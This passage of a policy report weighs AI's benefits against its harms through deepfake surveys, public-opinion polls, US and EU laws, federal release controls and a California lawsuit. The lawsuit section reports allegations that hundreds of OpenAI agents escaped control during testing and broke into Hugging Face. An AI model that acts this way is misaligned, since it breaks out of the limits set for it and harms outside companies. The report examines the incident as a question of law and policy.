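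A smaller survey gave a much lower figure. Tandem, which sells compliance software, asked 85 people at US banks, credit unions and other financial institutions, and 25% reported a deepfake incident. Another 21% were unsure whether criminals had targeted their organisation. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes the incidents as "suspected or confirmed" in one place and "known" in another, which are different standards. With only 85 respondents, the margin of error on the 25% would be about nine percentage points even if Tandem had chosen them at random.

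Both companies benefit if customers worry about deepfakes, and a sponsor chooses the survey's questions, respondents and headline. The results would be more useful if respondents reported how many incidents their company had confirmed, how it confirmed them, and how much money it lost to the criminals, excluding the cost of responding.

### What the public thinks

Independent pollsters have less reason to want an alarming result, but the wording of their questions still affects the answers. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls people online, and its respondents in China are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population, which may explain part of the gap.

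In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. People who were more concerned did not necessarily oppose AI.

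In Pew's surveys, Americans' views of AI vary widely with how it is used. In August 2024, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but 44% expected it to have a positive effect on medical care. In June 2025, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. Yet most wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%) and developing new medicines (66%).

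Respondents were less comfortable about fakes. About three-quarters said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, and 53% were not confident that they could. The experiments on impersonation suggest that their doubts are realistic.

Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. It found that 56% expected AI to be good for the country and 84% expected it to be good for medical care. They sound far more optimistic than the Delphi panel, partly because Pew also asked about benefits and partly because it chose people who work on AI, not specifically on its risks. Claims about what "AI experts" believe therefore mean little unless readers know how the pollster chose them.

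All these polls were taken before 2026, when AI began finding thousands of software flaws and running cyberattacks with little human help. Opinion may have changed since.

### One answer for many uses

Someone can say that AI will do more harm than good without rejecting any particular use of it. Two people might both want AI to help read mammograms, and both vote for a law against cloning voices without consent, yet answer the poll differently because of what has just happened to them. The one whose cancer was caught early might say that AI does more good, and the one whose father lost his savings to a cloned voice might say that it does more harm.

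The overall question also leaves out who gains and who is hurt, which a total can't settle, as the theory section explained. Lazer and colleagues found that time savings rose steeply with income, education and seniority. The Delphi experts thought that AI's users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to its risks, while its developers and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. A majority could therefore truthfully say that AI was good for them while a minority bore most of the harm.

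Pollsters could learn more by asking about actual choices, such as whether people would accept a delay before large bank transfers if it stopped some scams, or slower access to new AI models if it gave hospitals time to repair their software. They could then compare the answers of people who would benefit with those of people who would be worse off.

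## Laws: how governments weigh benefits against harms

Legislators can forbid a harmful act regardless of the tool used, put duties on the companies that make or supply the tool, or control who gets a model and when. The United States and the European Union now do some of each. The exemptions in their laws are often better evidence of how they weighed benefits against harms than the opening statements of purpose.

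### Laws against harmful acts

The calls that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's primary went out on 21 January 2024. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law. The law already banned most automated calls in an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient had agreed to them, so the FCC could act without waiting for Congress. Its ruling took effect immediately.

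The ruling leaves voice cloning legal. A clinic can still clone a patient's voice, and a company can still use a synthetic voice to call customers who have agreed. Emergency calls are exempt. The ruling mostly lets people decide for themselves, by giving or refusing consent, whether the calls are worth having. But read literally, it could cover Casey Harrell calling a friend's mobile phone in his synthetic voice. In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to make calls.

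Enforcement has had mixed results. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for faking the caller's number, not for cloning a voice. Kramer said he would not pay, and in June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The telephone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. In a separate case that June, the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a judge could still decide that it doesn't cover AI voices.

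The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone without consent, whether the picture is real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

The act exempts police work, court proceedings and legitimate medical, scientific or educational uses. It has no express exemption for satire, but it covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, which rules out obvious cartoons. It also excludes pictures of adults that are a matter of public concern. Because the act applies to publishing pictures or threatening to publish them, companies that make image generators have no duties under it, and someone who makes a fake but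 never shows it or threatens to show it commits no crime under it.

Civil-liberties groups object that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint. The act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, so a cautious platform will remove nearly everything that people complain about. Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a picture it removed, but a victim can't undo the spread of one. Judging which side is right would require a count of wrongful removals, which the act doesn't require platforms to publish.

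US law treats break-ins in a similar way. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created no new crime. It told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against offenders who use AI. Defenders can use the same models as intruders because testing a computer with its owner's permission is legal, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research.

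Laws like these place almost no burden on honest users, but enforcing them depends on finding a culprit. They are also poorly suited to intrusions that nobody intended, like the one at Hugging Face.

### Duties on the tool: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is close to the expected harm described in the theory section, but it leaves out benefits. Software that reads mammograms, for instance, generally counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, and a good trial result does not change its category. The act accounts for benefits mostly by leaving some systems alone. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes most AI systems as posing little or no risk and able to help with many of society's problems. A weather model, for example, is normally subject to no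 special requirements.

The labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. Ordinary editing tools are exempt from marking, as are certain uses the law permits for investigating crime. Satirists and artists must also disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

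Fraudsters will ignore these duties. The duties are also nearly unenforceable for open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues note, users can remove any labelling built into the weights.

The act also has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Free and open-weight models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork unless they reach this threshold. The threshold is a rough proxy for a model's ability, not a measure of its benefits or harms, and it becomes less reliable each year as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

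The definition excludes models that are still in research or development and not yet on sale. This saves laboratories a lot of paperwork, but experimental models can also cause harm, as when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion leaves only a partial gap, because a developer that already sells a systemic-risk model must also consider risks from its development work.

In summer 2026 the EU changed some of the dates in its AI Act. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) and *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) give the new dates for high-risk systems.

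| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| EU powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labelling duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make sexual fakes | Not in the 2024 act | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software that sorts job applications | August 2026 | December 2027 |
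| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The same amendment loosened the rules for useful but risky systems and tightened them for one harmful use with almost no benefit. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its announcement of the June vote, describes the delay as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The new ban goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it applies to AI systems that generate such images, and not just to people who publish them. Banning the system makes sense for an app with no other purpose, but the ban is harder to apply to a general image model that someone has adapted at home.

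In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has postponed the problem without solving it. This criticism seems right about the delay, which moved the deadline but left most of the duties in place.

### Control over who gets a model

US officials considered restricting open-weight models in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden's order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and commissioned a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024. It weighed the benefits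 of openness, such as competition, research and privacy, against the risk it adds. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues had also judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low. But monitoring protects people only if officials can act before a release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

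Trump's June 2026 executive order responded to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would make US companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the final order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to pick those partners together with officials.

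The order rules out using this arrangement as the basis for compulsory licences. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Ten days after the signing, the government imposed export controls that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favour a party or company when choosing who gets early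 access.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, quotes sources who said that officials now chose which organisations got early access. It also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases. These accounts can both be true, because a company that has just seen a rival lose two products for 18 days might hold back a release without being formally refused permission.

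The legal basis is also weak. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law "a strained fit" and notes that the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that compulsory approval would need a clear basis in an existing law or a new one from Congress. A draft Senate bill from September would provide that basis. It would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

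The government finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August 2026 but had still not published them on 13 October. That day *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), by the author of the Center for American Progress article, listed which models the scheme covers among the unknowns. Before the scheme was final, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it would exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption is easy to defend if those models are well behind the frontier. If they catch up, the scheme would exempt the models that nobody can withdraw after release while checking those that a company can switch off.

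As of December 2026, no federal law requires US developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the developer of a frontier model would be unwise to ignore a request to wait.

States have favored disclosure rules over controls on AI. California's frontier-model law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but they don't need approval to release a model. The law's preamble lists medicine and wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits. Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. A similar New York law is due to start on 1 January 2027. Both laws could be short-lived, because an order Trump signed in December 2025 called on Congress to override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

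### The California suit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which were not written for AI. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed earlier signs of their escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

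No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was.

In its complaint, California weighs AI's benefits against its harms. It lists medical diagnosis, drug research and protection from cyberattacks among the things AI can improve, then argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against a company's unsafe experiments. The theory section discusses this kind of harm to outsiders. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

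A court would need to choose the remedy carefully. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during tests, but the UK's AISI also tests models with the safeguards off to find out what they can do. Ordering OpenAI to keep such tests away from the internet would protect outsiders, but ordering it to keep the safeguards on would make the results much less informative.

The FTC has been investigating AI companies since summer 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could impose significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

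The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that injury is not "outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". This test is closer to the theorists' calculation than any other law in this section. But it does not assign numbers to the benefits or harms, so the agency and the courts would have to decide how to weigh a useful programming assistant against a break-in at another company.

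Deception is usually simpler to prove, because it depends on what a company promised. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. A developer that promised nothing would be harder to accuse, which discourages developers from making safety promises. California's frontier-model law partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans.

### Too slow for useful work, or too late for the harm

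Critics fear that release controls will hurt American innovation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor, warns that limits on frontier models could let Chinese rivals win. The delays measured so far are short compared with the best closed models' lead over open-weight ones. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and OpenAI got clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly 12 days after its limited preview began.

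Short delays can still do harm if they hold up defenders. At Project Glasswing's rate of repair, a government that kept a model from trusted partners for 30 days would delay maintainers' fixes for about 100 open-source flaws. Officials can avoid this delay by running their tests while the developer is still finishing its own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Commerce Department has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024 under voluntary agreements, without new laws.

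Two delays at two of the richest AI companies are also weak evidence about smaller ones. Small companies can't plan for rules they haven't read, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies saw the federal scheme in advance while open-source developers were largely left out.

Song cites an estimate that complying with Europe's rules for high-risk AI will cost €29,300 per system each year. A company selling a system to 100 hospitals could spread that cost at €293 each. A start-up with only one hospital as a customer would have to pay all of it, and might never offer the product. The figure is a forecast because most of the duties haven't begun, and nobody can yet compare it with the injuries the rules prevent.

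The opposite complaint is that rules come after the harm is done. Sexual deepfakes had been spreading for more than seven years when Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June controls partly because they came after Fable 5's release, when customers already depended on it, and because there were no agreed thresholds for what was too dangerous.

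One reply is that early rules can be wrong. The EU wrote its high-risk duties before the technical standards for meeting them existed, and the delay in those standards was a main reason the duties were postponed. Another reply is that older laws can fill the gap, as they did in the FCC's ruling. This works best when the harm resembles something the old law already covers. A cloned voice on an automated call is much like a recorded one, but there is little resemblance between a burglar and hundreds of AI agents that break into a company without anyone's instruction.

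No one knows yet whether any of these laws has reduced harm. The FBI's figures for AI-related losses start only in 2025, after the robocall ruling, and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models are four months old. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a September meeting of European regulators with enforcement priorities and recent incidents on the agenda. This suggests that regulators are active, but it doesn't show that the laws are working. Because the rules for high-risk systems were postponed, regulators have until December 2027 to record how often those systems injure or wrong people without the rules in force. They will need that record to judge whether the rules make a difference.
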